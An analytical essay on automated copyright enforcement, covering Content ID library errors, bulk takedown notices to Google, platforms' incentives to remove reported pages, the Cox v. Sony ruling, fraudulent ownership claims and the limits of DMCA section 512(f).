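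Content ID can already vary its instructions by country, but it lacks reliable data. YouTube doesn't require an expiry date, so the German claim continues after the German term runs out unless somebody at the label remembers to change the declaration. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID fails to account for regional variation in protection, as one would expect from records like these.

Even if ownership records were perfect, whether a use is lawful would still depend on the country. YouTube notes that exceptions are narrower in the EU than in the United States, and that a use in the EU must fit a specific category such as quotation, criticism or parody. A video essay could be fair use in the United States without fitting any of the EU categories.

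### Copies that nobody claims

Uploaders usually find out about wrong claims because YouTube emails them, but an owner whose film is playing on a stranger's channel may never hear about it. There are therefore fewer good stories about under-enforcement, and they tend to come from people with a commercial interest.

Maruccia reports in *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* that a 2025 study by Adalytics, a company that studies where advertisers' money goes, identified more than 9,000 alleged violations on YouTube, with over 250 million views between them. They included full-length films still in cinemas, Netflix exclusives and live college football. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* there, which opened in cinemas on 23 May 2025.

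YouTube's spokesperson, Jack Malon, dismissed the study as marketing. He said that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year and that owners choose to leave about 90% of flagged videos up. He argued that Adalytics couldn't call a video illicit without knowing what its owner had decided. This is a fair objection to Adalytics's total, since a studio might be content to earn advertising money from an old sitcom. It is much less convincing for a film in its opening weeks, when the studio is trying to sell cinema tickets. The 2.2 billion figure doesn't help much in judging how many copies Content ID missed, because it counts only the copies the system found. Adalytics can't supply a miss rate either, because it searched for violations rather than taking a random sample of films.

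In an earlier study, Gray and Suzor (2020) took a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos, trained a language model to sort them by subject, and checked which ones had disappeared and why. Removal rates were very high for videos associated with film piracy and for sports streams and highlights. This is compatible with what Adalytics found, because YouTube may remove most pirated films eventually and still have thousands up on any given day, and a new film can attract a large audience before YouTube removes it. Adalytics began its study because several clients had found that 60% of their ad spending was going to YouTube videos that were no longer available.

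Removals of gameplay videos were rare by comparison. Gray and Suzor concluded that game publishers were largely not enforcing their rights, and that music owners were usually responsible when a gameplay video was removed. Publishers may regard the videos as free publicity. A missing claim isn't always a failure, because an owner may not want to make a claim that the law would allow. The audit's 45% is also harder to interpret for this reason, since some labels may have deliberately set Content ID to ignore short clips.

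But choice doesn't explain why major labels do better than independent ones. Bechtold and colleagues found that the majors used Content ID more effectively and got more effective enforcement of their music. They attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on access. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* requires an owner to show both exclusive rights and a need for the system. Smaller creators can apply for the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of their videos on other channels and lets them decide what to do about each one. According to YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report*, they must have been the first to upload the video to YouTube. That condition is a sensible check on ownership, but it seems to exclude a filmmaker whose work was first uploaded by a pirate.

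### Why the errors go both ways

The audit found over-enforcement and under-enforcement at the same rate in the same system. A badly chosen match threshold would not by itself explain this, because moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes platforms in the United States and the EU as having gone from under-enforcing to over-enforcing to avoid lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits may well have made platforms stricter, but that alone would not explain equal rates of both errors. Segura Moreiras (2025), who models copyright filters as an economist, likewise starts from the observation that they often remove legitimate material and leave infringing material up.

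The contents of the library are a better explanation. Many works that should be in it are missing, and many others are listed with the wrong owner, the wrong country or no end date. Missing entries cause under-enforcement, and bad entries cause over-enforcement. Because the two errors come from different entries, one can rise without the other falling.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits what better matching can do. Let c be the share of infringing uploads for which the library holds a usable reference file and an instruction to claim, and let m be the chance that the matcher finds a copy when it has such a file. Then

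share of infringing uploads missed = 1 − c × m

In the audit the share missed was 45%, so c × m was 0.55. Suppose m is 95%, a cautious figure for clean copies, since Weinstein and Moreno's software recognised 99.5% of clips from its own library. Then c is about 58%, and even a perfect matcher would only reduce the share missed from 45% to 42%. Improving the matcher would make a bigger difference if it were much worse than that, but for ordinary copies of commercial songs, adding more owners to the library would probably help more.

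Whether better matching reduces over-enforcement depends on the cause. A matcher that could reliably tell one pianist from another would have spared Lisitsa, and probably Rhodes. Better matching would have made no difference to the law school's panel, and with a contaminated reference file like Scripps's, it would only find more non-infringing videos.

Cleaning up the library is mostly dull clerical work, and the people best placed to do it have limited reason to, because most of the harm from a bad entry falls on uploaders, while claimants would have to pay for the checking. Claimants can reasonably reply that they can't check everything either. Naxos, a classical music company, has about 2.5 million tracks. At one minute per track, checking them all once would take a full-time employee about 20 years. The company depends on YouTube's and Facebook's systems to protect the labels it distributes.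 "We're at the mercy of automation," its video manager, Duncan Hammons, wrote in an email quoted in an article that the Daily Herald carried.

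## How mass takedown notices are sent and why platforms accept them

Content ID works only on YouTube. To get a page out of Google's search results, or a file off most other websites, a claimant has to send a takedown notice. People used to write these notices by hand. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that Google received only 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008. In 2025, Google received more than that every ten seconds. Most of the increase comes from notice robots, programs that search for copies and send the notices.

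### From a search to a notice

Suppose a publisher hires an enforcement vendor to protect a new novel. The vendor's robot searches websites for the title and the author's name. Rights holders and vendors told Urban and colleagues that their robots look for matching titles, artists' names and similar signs of a copy, whereas Content ID compares the sound or pictures themselves. The senders restrict the search terms to avoid catching reviews and parodies.

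People make decisions at this stage, though more often about whole sites than about single pages. At one sender, staff judge whether each site the robot finds is "dedicated to infringement" or has a community character, like a fan site. Material found on a site in the first group gets little further scrutiny, while material found on a fan site gets an additional review. Staff recheck the sites periodically in case they have changed.

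The robot fills in a template with the title, the web addresses (URLs) it has found, the vendor's contact details and the statements that section 512 requires. One notice can contain thousands of requests, each to remove one URL. In 2012 Google received 441,370 notices containing more than 54 million requests. The template includes the statement of good faith belief, so the vendor makes that statement about pages that perhaps nobody there has opened.

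The vendor then submits the notices in bulk. Google runs a Trusted Copyright Removal Program for senders that need to report thousands of URLs a day and have a record of accuracy, which doesn't have to be perfect. Urban and colleagues cite earlier research in which Google granted 96.2% of trusted senders' requests, slightly less than its overall rate of 97.5%. For three of those senders, it granted less than 86%.

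Google says it takes about six hours on average to process a takedown request. It doesn't publish how it decides, but TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm probably approves requests unless there are clear signs of a mistake. Google says it may refuse if the request gives too little information, if it can't find the material, if the use looks like fair use, or if the sender seems to be misusing the process. It turned down a film studio that wanted to delist the IMDb page for its own film, and a driving school that accused a competitor of copying an alphabetical list of places.

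Automation made takedown notices cheaper to send, so platforms received more of them. Large platforms automated their processing to cope, which made sending cheaper still and encouraged senders to automate further. Most platforms never automated their processing. Of the 29 that responded to Urban and colleagues, the majority still had people reviewing the notices, and nine had received fewer than 100 in 2013.

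### Reporting pages before Google finds them

Google Search received requests to remove more than 5 billion URLs in 2025, or about 14 million a day. Link-Busters, which works for major book publishers, sent over 3.2 billion of them. The next largest sender, Rivendell, sent about 420 million. TorrentFreak gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of URLs reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Removed from search results | about 54% |
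| Not in Google's index | about 35% |
| Already reported | about 8% |
| No action | about 3% |

The 35% that were not in the index come to more than 1.7 billion URLs. Reporting them can still help the claimant, because Google accepts notices for any URL and keeps a reported page out of its results if its crawler finds the page later.

Claimants want to report addresses before Google has visited them because pirate sites keep moving. TorrentFreak's *Google's Piracy Purge* describes MP3-ripping sites that kept changing their URLs in response to removals, so a single homepage could lead to dozens or hundreds of takedowns. After US authorities seized the domains of Z-Library, an unauthorised online library, in 2022, it reappeared on many others. A robot that can predict a site's new addresses can report them before Google visits them.

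Vendors report guessed URLs in bulk because each extra guess costs them almost nothing. If a vendor spends $10 to report a million more URLs, and only one in 10,000 would ever have turned up in a search, it has kept 100 pages out of Google for ten cents each. The other 999,900 reports achieve nothing, but nobody charges the vendor for them.

Some senders report far more URLs that are not in Google's index than others do. Van der Sar analysed Google's data up to 28 November 2026 in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, had reported about 194 million URLs on one rival video site that year, and 98% were not in the index. Publishers had reported about 85 million URLs on one domain of Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, and Google had removed 96% of them. The share of all reported URLs that were not in the index rose from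 about a quarter in May to 54% in November, largely because of Aylo.

Sending many notices may also help a claimant by pushing a whole site down in Google's search results, because Google counts valid removal notices against a site as one of hundreds of ranking signals. One respondent told Urban and colleagues that it now sends notices to Google Search only when they are likely to have this effect.

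An anonymous vendor employee's less flattering explanation was that clients like Google because its public report shows them how many links the vendor has removed. Urban and colleagues were not wholly convinced, since vendors already report to their clients directly, but they thought the public totals could help a vendor win new business. If so, reporting many links benefits the vendor whether or not it reduces piracy.

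The total number of URLs reported is a poor measure of piracy. Link-Busters reported almost exactly 10 million URLs a day for most of the second half of September 2026, but only 481 on 4 October. Van der Sar found no explanation for the drop, and the number of pirated books online is very unlikely to have fallen that sharply in a week.

### How many notices are wrong

The most careful study of errors in automated takedown notices uses data from 2013. Urban and colleagues obtained all 108,331,663 takedown requests that Lumen, a public archive of these requests, had received over six months. Google Search was the recipient of 99.8% of them. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, all of which appeared to be automated. With a team of law students, they compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted.

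In 4.2% of the requests, the material reported plainly did not match the copyrighted work. A music trade group acting for the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. A vendor working for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*. Another request, meant to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, pointed to page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent".

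Across the whole archive, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million requests. The study gives a range of 2 to 7 million, but that range uses the margin of error for a share near 50%. For a share as small as 4.2%, a sample of this size supports a narrower range of about 3.6 to 5.5 million.

The study's better-known figure is that 28.4% of requests were questionable, though some of these would have proved valid on closer review. In 10.6% of the sample, it was hard to tell which material the sender meant, usually because the link led to a page listing many works. At least 4.6% failed to identify the work supposedly copied. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair uses, such as remixes and covers, and 2.3% seemed to be about something other than copyright, such as a trademark. When the material was already gone, as in 26% of cases, the researchers assumed that the request was valid, so they probably missed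 some errors.

Even an obvious mismatch doesn't always mean that someone lost lawful material. The notice for *The House of Usher* was wrong because the sender had no authority over that film, but the file may well have been pirated anyway, so removing the link may not have harmed anyone with a right to post it.

Notices written by people were no better than automated ones. Urban and colleagues also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% raised serious questions. One woman in a dispute over modelling photographs had sent more than half of the requests. Without hers, the share was 36.8%, still higher than for automated notices. People more often complained about something that copyright doesn't cover, while automated notices more often left the subject of the complaint unclear.

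*Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) used software instead of law students to check the notices, so it could cover nearly 3.4 million notices from 2011 to 2015, but only for faults a program can detect. At least 5.5% of the notices lacked a description of the copyrighted work. At least 9.8% contained empty requests, named the wrong site or listed dead links. Urban and colleagues had also found senders reporting dead links. One vendor, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

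Automated senders rarely got the formalities wrong. According to Copyright EVIDENCE's *Seng (2021)*, a summary of the study, only 0.02% of notices had errors in items such as signatures and statements of accuracy, as expected when a web form requires them. Signatures and sworn statements are supposed to make a sender stop and think, but a program can supply them millions of times without anyone doing so.

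Acceptance by a platform doesn't show that a notice was valid. A former Microsoft employee who wrongly claimed ownership asked for the removal of 259,731 items, and platforms rejected only 2,950, or 1.14%. For comparison, Google rejected about 2.5% of requests from all senders in 2011 and 2012. Some of the items may have infringed somebody else's copyright, but the platforms evidently weren't checking whether the sender owned it.

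### Why removing is usually the cheaper choice

A platform that receives a notice can remove the material or leave it up. Let p be the probability that the material infringes. Let L be the platform's expected liability if it leaves infringing material up, and C what the platform itself loses by removing lawful material. On average, leaving the material up costs p × L and removing it costs (1 − p) × C. The platform does better to remove it when

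p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (L + C)

L is the chance that the owner sues and wins, multiplied by the damages. The Congressional Research Service explains that a successful copyright owner in the United States can seek statutory damages, which the law sets at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table assumes a 1% chance that the owner sues and wins. It gives the lowest p at which the platform should remove a page, for pages worth $1 and $100 to the platform.

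| Damages per work | L | Remove if p is above (C = $1) | Remove if p is above (C = $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | $7.50 | 12% | 93% |
| $30,000 | $300 | 0.3% | 25% |
| $150,000 | $1,500 | 0.07% | 6% |

If the damages would be $30,000, the platform should remove a page worth $1 even when it is 99% sure that the page is lawful. *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, a short article in Communications of the ACM on the same research by Urban and colleagues, likewise describes removing everything as the safest path for a platform that can no longer check each notice. In the longer study, senior staff at one platform met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving up wrongly targeted material.

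The rule also fits the requests that Google refuses. Every year claimants report pages on Wikipedia, IMDb, the *New York Times* and government websites, and TorrentFreak finds that Google usually catches these errors if the site has a certain audience and reputation. Dropping a Wikipedia entry would make Google's results visibly worse, so C is high, and Google has good reason to think that p is low for such sites. For a small blog, C is lower and Google has less reason to think that p is low.

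A platform could check each reported page before deciding whether to remove it, but checking costs money. Suppose 5% of reported pages are lawful and removing one of them costs the platform $1. A perfect check would then save an average of five cents per page, while one minute of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. Google would have needed about 42,000 full-time reviewers to spend a minute on every URL reported in 2025, and the largest team that Urban and colleagues heard of had 30.

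Platforms that receive few notices can read them, and they reject a far larger share. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. Their notices probably differed from the ones automated systems send to Google, so closer reading may explain only part of the difference in rejection rates.

The formula simplifies the law in two ways. Courts award damages per work, not per link, so the fiftieth link to the same novel adds little to what a platform might owe. But a platform that handles infringement badly can lose its safe harbour altogether. The internet provider Cox lost its safe harbour because it had no reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and a jury then awarded music companies $1 billion.

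C includes only the platform's own loss, because the DMCA shields the platform from paying for what the removal costs the person who posted the page. Suppose removing a page costs its owner $500. With L at $300 and C at $1, counting that loss would raise the threshold from 0.3% to 63%. The owner could object with a counter-notice, but few people file one, and Google says it often has no effective way to tell a website's owner about a removal from Search.

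### What Cox v. Sony does to the liability term

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* left statutory damages unchanged but made platforms less likely to lose in court. The jury had awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. Lower courts had allowed such awards when a provider knew about particular infringers and kept serving them. After *Cox*, a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

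Suppose this cuts the chance of a successful lawsuit a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With damages of $30,000, L falls from $300 to $3. For a page worth $1 to the platform, the threshold rises from 0.3% to 25%. Roughly 70% of the requests in Urban and colleagues' sample raised no question, so a platform that knows only that a notice came from a bulk sender should still remove the page. For a page worth $100, the threshold rises from 25% to 97%, and the platform should keep the page unless it is nearly certain that the page infringes. The ruling would therefore mainly protect pages that platforms already had a reason to keep.

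The drop in L may also be much smaller for websites than for internet providers. *getting online copyright right*, on the George Washington Law Review's website, points out that hosts like YouTube can now argue that they had no intent to infringe even after receiving a specific notice. It is uncertain whether courts will accept that argument. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photographer's case against Twitter (now X) go ahead. The photographer had sent more than 100 notices, which Twitter allegedly ignored. Frankfurt Kurnit's *how courts are starting to apply cox* explains that the court distinguished the two companies because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, harshly criticizes the court's reasoning, which treats leaving a picture up as something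 Twitter actively did.

*Cox* also left in place the separate doctrine of vicarious liability, under which a company can owe damages if it profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. A lower court had found Cox not liable under this doctrine because the company charged subscribers a flat fee whatever they did online. A website that earns advertising money from each view might find it harder to argue that it doesn't profit directly from infringement.

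Platforms also have a reason to carry on as before, as Perkins Coie expects them to. White & Case's *The Cox effect* warns online shops that if they abandon a working takedown process, a court may be more willing to infer that they intended the infringement. Google has carried on so far. Van der Sar counted about 3.4 billion URLs reported to Google between early May and late November 2026. Google removed 2.18 billion and found that 1.14 billion were not in its index. Fewer than 3% were still under review or led to no action, about the same share as it declined to act on in 2025.

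### The rights holders' case for automation

Rights holders say they automated because pirate sites had done so. They told Urban and colleagues about sites that copy everything across several domains, change their links automatically and repost files soon after removal. A person who reports one link at a time can't keep up. Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning composer, told a congressional committee in 2014 that she had to spend "countless hours" trying to get her music taken down, mostly without success. In 2012, individuals sent 2% of the notices Google received, but only 0.2% of the requests.

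The problem has since spread beyond websites. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,057 channels on the messaging service Telegram that shared pirated films and television. They had offered 19,033 titles and drawn 4.85 billion views. Many sent viewers through a chain of other channels or bots before they reached the video, and some advertised a backup channel in case Telegram closed the main one. Gyawali and colleagues put the loss to rights holders at $17.49 billion or more, about $3.60 per view. That seems high, since many viewers would presumably not have paid, but the case for automation doesn't depend on it. The researchers built a tool that finds new piracy channels and assembles the evidence for a report. In 61 days, it helped get 524 channels and 71 bots taken down.

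In 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office largely agreed with the rights holders. In its report on section 512, the office found that the balance Congress had intended between platforms and copyright owners had tilted against the owners. It proposed adjusting the law rather than replacing it.

The rights holders' best argument is probably that software doesn't need to assess each page well if people have chosen the right sites. Link-Busters mostly targets shadow libraries, which offer unauthorised copies of books and articles, and TorrentFreak credits it with a good record of accuracy. Some books on these sites may be out of copyright, but a random page there is far more likely to infringe than a random page on a blog. Urban and colleagues found the same emphasis in 2013. At least two-thirds of the requests in their sample concerned torrent or file-search sites, and under 1% concerned social media,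 blogs or personal websites. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* accepts that mistakes on dedicated pirate sites do little damage to lawful expression, but objects that senders use the same methods on sites where most of the material is lawful.

Mass takedown notices don't end piracy, and some rights holders don't expect them to. In the interviews, they said they send notices to search engines to make infringing copies "a little bit harder to find". That is a reasonable aim, but the number of removals doesn't measure whether they achieve it. When Google removes a link to a book and the site puts the same book on a new domain, the vendor reports the new link too. The total then goes up by two, although the book is as easy to find as before.

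## How false ownership claims exploit the system

Most people who send takedown notices represent a copyright owner. Platforms have no register in which to look up who owns a work, so they treat a sender who represents nobody much the same way. In most countries, a work is copyrighted as soon as someone creates it, without any filing. American owners generally have to register a work before they sue over it, but not before they send a notice. Platforms also can't tell whether an uploader has paid for a song, because licences are private contracts.

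In a court complaint against two men it accused of sending fraudulent takedown notices, Google (2023) argued that the law makes the claimant vouch for ownership because the claimant is better placed than the platform to know who owns the work. This works if the claimant is honest, but a dishonest claimant can submit the same form with a false claim.

People make false claims to collect money, to hurt a competitor or critic, or to control a work whose owner is missing. Outsiders often have trouble telling which motive is behind a claim, or whether the claimant sincerely believes it.

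### Collecting other people's royalties

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv to collect royalties on music that wasn't theirs. Teran admitted that they had falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Arizona. They received about $23.4 million.

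TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* explains that MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID, so it worked through a trusted company that did. Once MediaMuv's claims were in the system, Content ID worked as usual, finding videos that contained the songs, perhaps without any errors, and redirecting the advertising revenue.

The scheme lasted almost four years, according to TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*, perhaps partly because the average loss was small. It took $23.4 million from 50,000 songs, which is $468 per song, or about $10 a month. Popular songs must have earned much more and most songs less. A musician who had never collected anything from other people's videos would hardly notice losing $10 a month.

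Uploaders weren't much of a check either. Someone who puts a stranger's song in a holiday video knows that somebody else owns the song, but has no way of knowing that the owner isn't MediaMuv. Disputes can catch false claims on an uploader's own work, but they are much less likely to catch false claims on a third person's work.

The scheme ended in a criminal investigation by the US tax authority. In November 2021 a federal grand jury charged the two men with 30 counts of conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. They had spent some of the money on property, sports cars and jewellery. After hundreds of artists came forward, the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*),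 about 14% of what they took.

### Removing competitors and critics

A false claimant can make a page disappear without using Content ID. In its 2023 complaint, Google alleged that Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men living in Vietnam, had used at least 65 Google accounts to report more than 117,000 web addresses as infringing. They appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and they mostly targeted other online shops, particularly T-shirt sellers. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were also fraudulent.

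The notices were sent under false names, including Amazon, NBC News and the Philadelphia Eagles, an American football team. One sender, supposedly acting for Elon Musk, objected to a T-shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician" on it. Another was a company whose address in Albuquerque was a family home, and the homeowner had never heard of the company.

Google's form includes the usual sworn statement of authority and a warning that false statements can lead to damages, which evidently didn't deter the defendants. Google told the court that it checks requests with software and human review, but large numbers of the defendants' requests got through. Google could easily have missed them, because 117,000 addresses is about as many as claimants reported to it every 12 minutes in 2025.

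Neither man responded to the lawsuit, so in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment. The judgment permanently banned them from sending Google notices that falsely assert ownership and from opening Google accounts. Google had originally sued for damages as well, but it sought no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The ban probably has little force against people abroad who had already been using false names. Since nobody contested the case, the court never tested Google's evidence at a trial.

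False notices can also hide journalism. On 25 March 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette published an investigation into Clickout Media, a British search-marketing firm. It reported that the firm bought respected news sites and used their standing in Google's results to promote online casinos. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the article had vanished from Google's search results by 30 March. An anonymous complainant had told Google that the article copied their own work "word for word", but the supposed original was a 2024 article in The Verge, which had not filed the complaint. The Verge article was about Google cracking down on dubious search marketing, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026).

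A similar complaint removed a follow-up report by the website Search Engine Land. Google reversed both removals within days, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*. Nobody has shown who sent the complaints, and Clickout Media's obvious interest in having the articles removed doesn't prove that it was the sender.

In June, Google removed a second Press Gazette article from its search results after a copyright claim. The article was about AI-generated reporters on three sports sites that Clickout Media had bought. The sender called itself DRF Corp and cited a Reddit post about casinos as the original, according to Ponsford (2026) in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*. Google restored the article by 2 July. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence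 reporting around the world* that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests. Google didn't notify Press Gazette of either removal, and the publication learned of them from search-marketing professionals who were following the story.

A false notice can succeed even if the platform later reverses the removal, because news articles usually get most of their readers in the first few days and the formal counter-notice procedure takes at least ten business days. Press Gazette got its March article back much sooner, after asking Google for comment, and the removal brought the investigation extra publicity. A small website in Nicaragua or Tanzania can't count on a quick reversal or publicity. The campaign group Access Now told Waugh that governments in Nicaragua, Tanzania and Ecuador use false notices against journalists and activists. In Nicaragua, media outlets received notices for publishing the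 president's speeches.

Google replies that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid notices, which is probably true because a few large vendors send most of the requests. DRF's 10,000 requests would be about 0.0002% of the addresses reported in 2025. But that share is a poor measure of the harm, because someone who wants to bury one article needs only one successful notice.

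### Claiming works that nobody defends

Normally the real owner can contradict a false claim. If the owner is missing, or the work is in the public domain, there may be nobody with the authority to do so.

*Cookie's Bustle* is a computer game that the Japanese company Rodik published in 1999. It has been out of print for decades, and nobody knows who owns Rodik's rights now. That probably makes it an orphan work, meaning a work still under copyright whose owner can't be identified or found. The Video Game History Foundation, an American non-profit archive that holds a rare physical copy, tells the game's story in *We've freed Cookie's Bustle from copyright hell*.

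Since 2022, a company called Graceware has had takedown notices sent against gameplay videos, screenshots, fan art, English subtitles and even chat messages about the game. One notice targeted a page on the foundation's website which stated that the foundation owned a copy. The page had no pictures and marked the game files as unavailable.

The notices name a person called Brandon White as the copyright owner. White's evidence is a set of 2021 entries with Interoco, a private German company that stores files online. Such an entry can show at most that somebody had a file on a certain date. The foundation compares relying on one to posting yourself a *Super Mario Bros.* cartridge and citing the postmark as proof that you own the game's copyright.

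Graceware's notices went out through Ukie, the British games industry's trade body, which offers its members free takedowns and charges small companies less than £1,000 a year to join. Web Capio, which runs the service, had advertised automated notices and said that links with a high match rate needed no manual check. Its head told the foundation that he had reported most of the links in good faith because Graceware was the source. The platforms trusted Ukie, which in turn trusted Graceware, even though Graceware's proof was something White had filed.

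In December 2025 the foundation's lawyer asked how the 2021 entries related to a game published in 1999, and got no answer. Ukie suspended the notices in 2026 after the foundation sent it the findings, but had resumed them by 20 April without offering any evidence that the foundation was wrong. The foundation is a party to this dispute, and it doesn't rule out that White bought the rights. White may even believe the claim. But buying the rights would not make every drawing of the main character or mention of the title an infringement.

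During the pandemic, Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded 50 seconds of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song that no one owns. She later put the video on YouTube, where it drew 125,000 views. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that a company called Media Nov Records claimed the video, and that YouTube took it down in October 2026 and put a strike on her channel.

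Shokin sent two counter-notices. YouTube rejected both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. Nobody owns the song, and the rights in the recording were presumably her own. In practice YouTube was sending her to Media Nov, which didn't answer her emails and which she couldn't reach by phone. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a 404 Media reporter, explaining that the video "has not generated revenue or received views". YouTube restored her recording about a day later.

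Media Nov told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. The four that 404 Media looked at each had hundreds of videos of electronic loops playing over AI-generated pictures, many with fewer than 100 views. The company's website advertises automated takedowns and software that recognises clients' music. It gives 1996 as the company's founding year, but the Irish company register lists 10 October 2025.

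Media Nov may have claimed the video by mistake. A sample company called Loopmasters had been selling Shokin's recording, at first without her knowledge, and music producers had used her voice in dozens of tracks. If one of those tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, its software could have matched the track to her video and treated the original as the copy. That would be the same error as in NASA's case, where a borrower's file led to a claim on the source. This is only a guess, because Media Nov didn't say which of its works had matched. Either way, the effect on Shokin was the same, and neither her counter-notices nor a letter from Loopmasters to Media Nov got the video back.

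### Why the law rarely punishes a false notice

Section 512(f) of the DMCA is supposed to deter false claims by making anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement pay the resulting damages and legal costs. The hard part is usually proving that the claimant knew the claim was false.

The leading case is *Lenz v. Universal*. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and in 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that claimants must consider fair use before they send a notice. This was a limited victory for uploaders, because the court also kept its earlier rule that a claimant's belief only has to be sincere, so a claimant who considers fair use and gets it badly wrong isn't liable. In the first version of its ruling, the court suggested that software might do some of the review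 for fair use. It deleted that passage in 2016, which left it unclear what a vendor has to do when a program selects the targets.

A ruling of August 2026 shows how little thought a sender has to give to fair use before filing a takedown notice. A public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, had YouTube remove fifteen clips of city meetings from Channel 781, a volunteer news channel. YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel, days before a local election. The employee who sent the notices had read an email about fair use and watched a short YouTube video about it. The judge accepted that the employee's analysis "may have been deficient", but dismissed the case because he had sincerely considered fair use. EFF, which represents Channel 781, plans to appeal and says there was evidence that the station objected to political use of its footage.

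In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls predicting over a decade earlier that a claimant could escape liability by saying it had considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply.

The sincerity rule has some merit, because fair use is difficult even for judges and a stricter test could ruin a photographer who misjudged it in good faith. But the rule also gives companies a reason to know as little as possible about the pages they report. Courts have started to close this loophole by treating wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding the truth, as a form of knowledge (Goldman, 2026, *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*).

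*Lenz* matters less for outright fraud. Someone who pretends to act for Amazon knows that the notice is false, so the sincerity rule doesn't protect them. But uploaders who can't find the sender and get them to pay receive nothing from section 512(f), however strong their case.

Some courts also read section 512(f) as not covering false ownership claims. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) describes a case in which a rival used takedown notices to get Ningbo Yituo's washing machines removed from Amazon. Ningbo Yituo sued, arguing that the rival didn't own the drawing it relied on. In October 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the claim, ruling that section 512(f) covers false statements about infringement, not about authorship or ownership. The court also found no bad faith, and Ningbo Yituo had to pay about $27,000 in legal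 fees over a related state-law claim. Courts often rule that section 512(f) displaces state-law claims over false notices, so a target may have nothing else to sue under.

Two months earlier, a judge in the same federal district had decided that a complaint from Underwood, who ran a YouTube channel, justified a default judgment. Coallier had claimed rights over all Shakespeare's plays and got recordings removed from the channel, but owned only translations of two plays, neither of which was on it. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, except that the rival washing machine company defended itself and Coallier did not.

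The other successes that Goldman reports from 2025 are less encouraging for uploaders, because they went to copyright owners who were challenging false counter-notices:

| Case | Date | Who relied on section 512(f) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Underwood v. Coallier* | August 2025 | Uploader | Merits supported a default judgment |
| *Global Brothers v. Golby* | October 2025 | Copyright owner | Won without a trial |
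| *Gharavi v. Kumar* | December 2025 | Copyright owner | Judge found the claim likely to succeed, before hearing the other side |
| *Sosa v. YouTube* | May 2026 | Uploader | Case may proceed |
| *Peterson v. Berggren* | September 2026 | Sellers whose artwork a notice removed | Counterclaim may proceed |

*Sosa* could become the most important of these cases for automated enforcement. Warner Brothers had a video removed for allegedly infringing *The Batman*, and the uploader says that anyone who watched it would have seen that it didn't. The judge allowed the uploader to seek evidence about how the studio's agents review material before they report it. If courts regularly allowed this, vendors would have to explain their procedures, and those that never look at what they report would face more legal risk.

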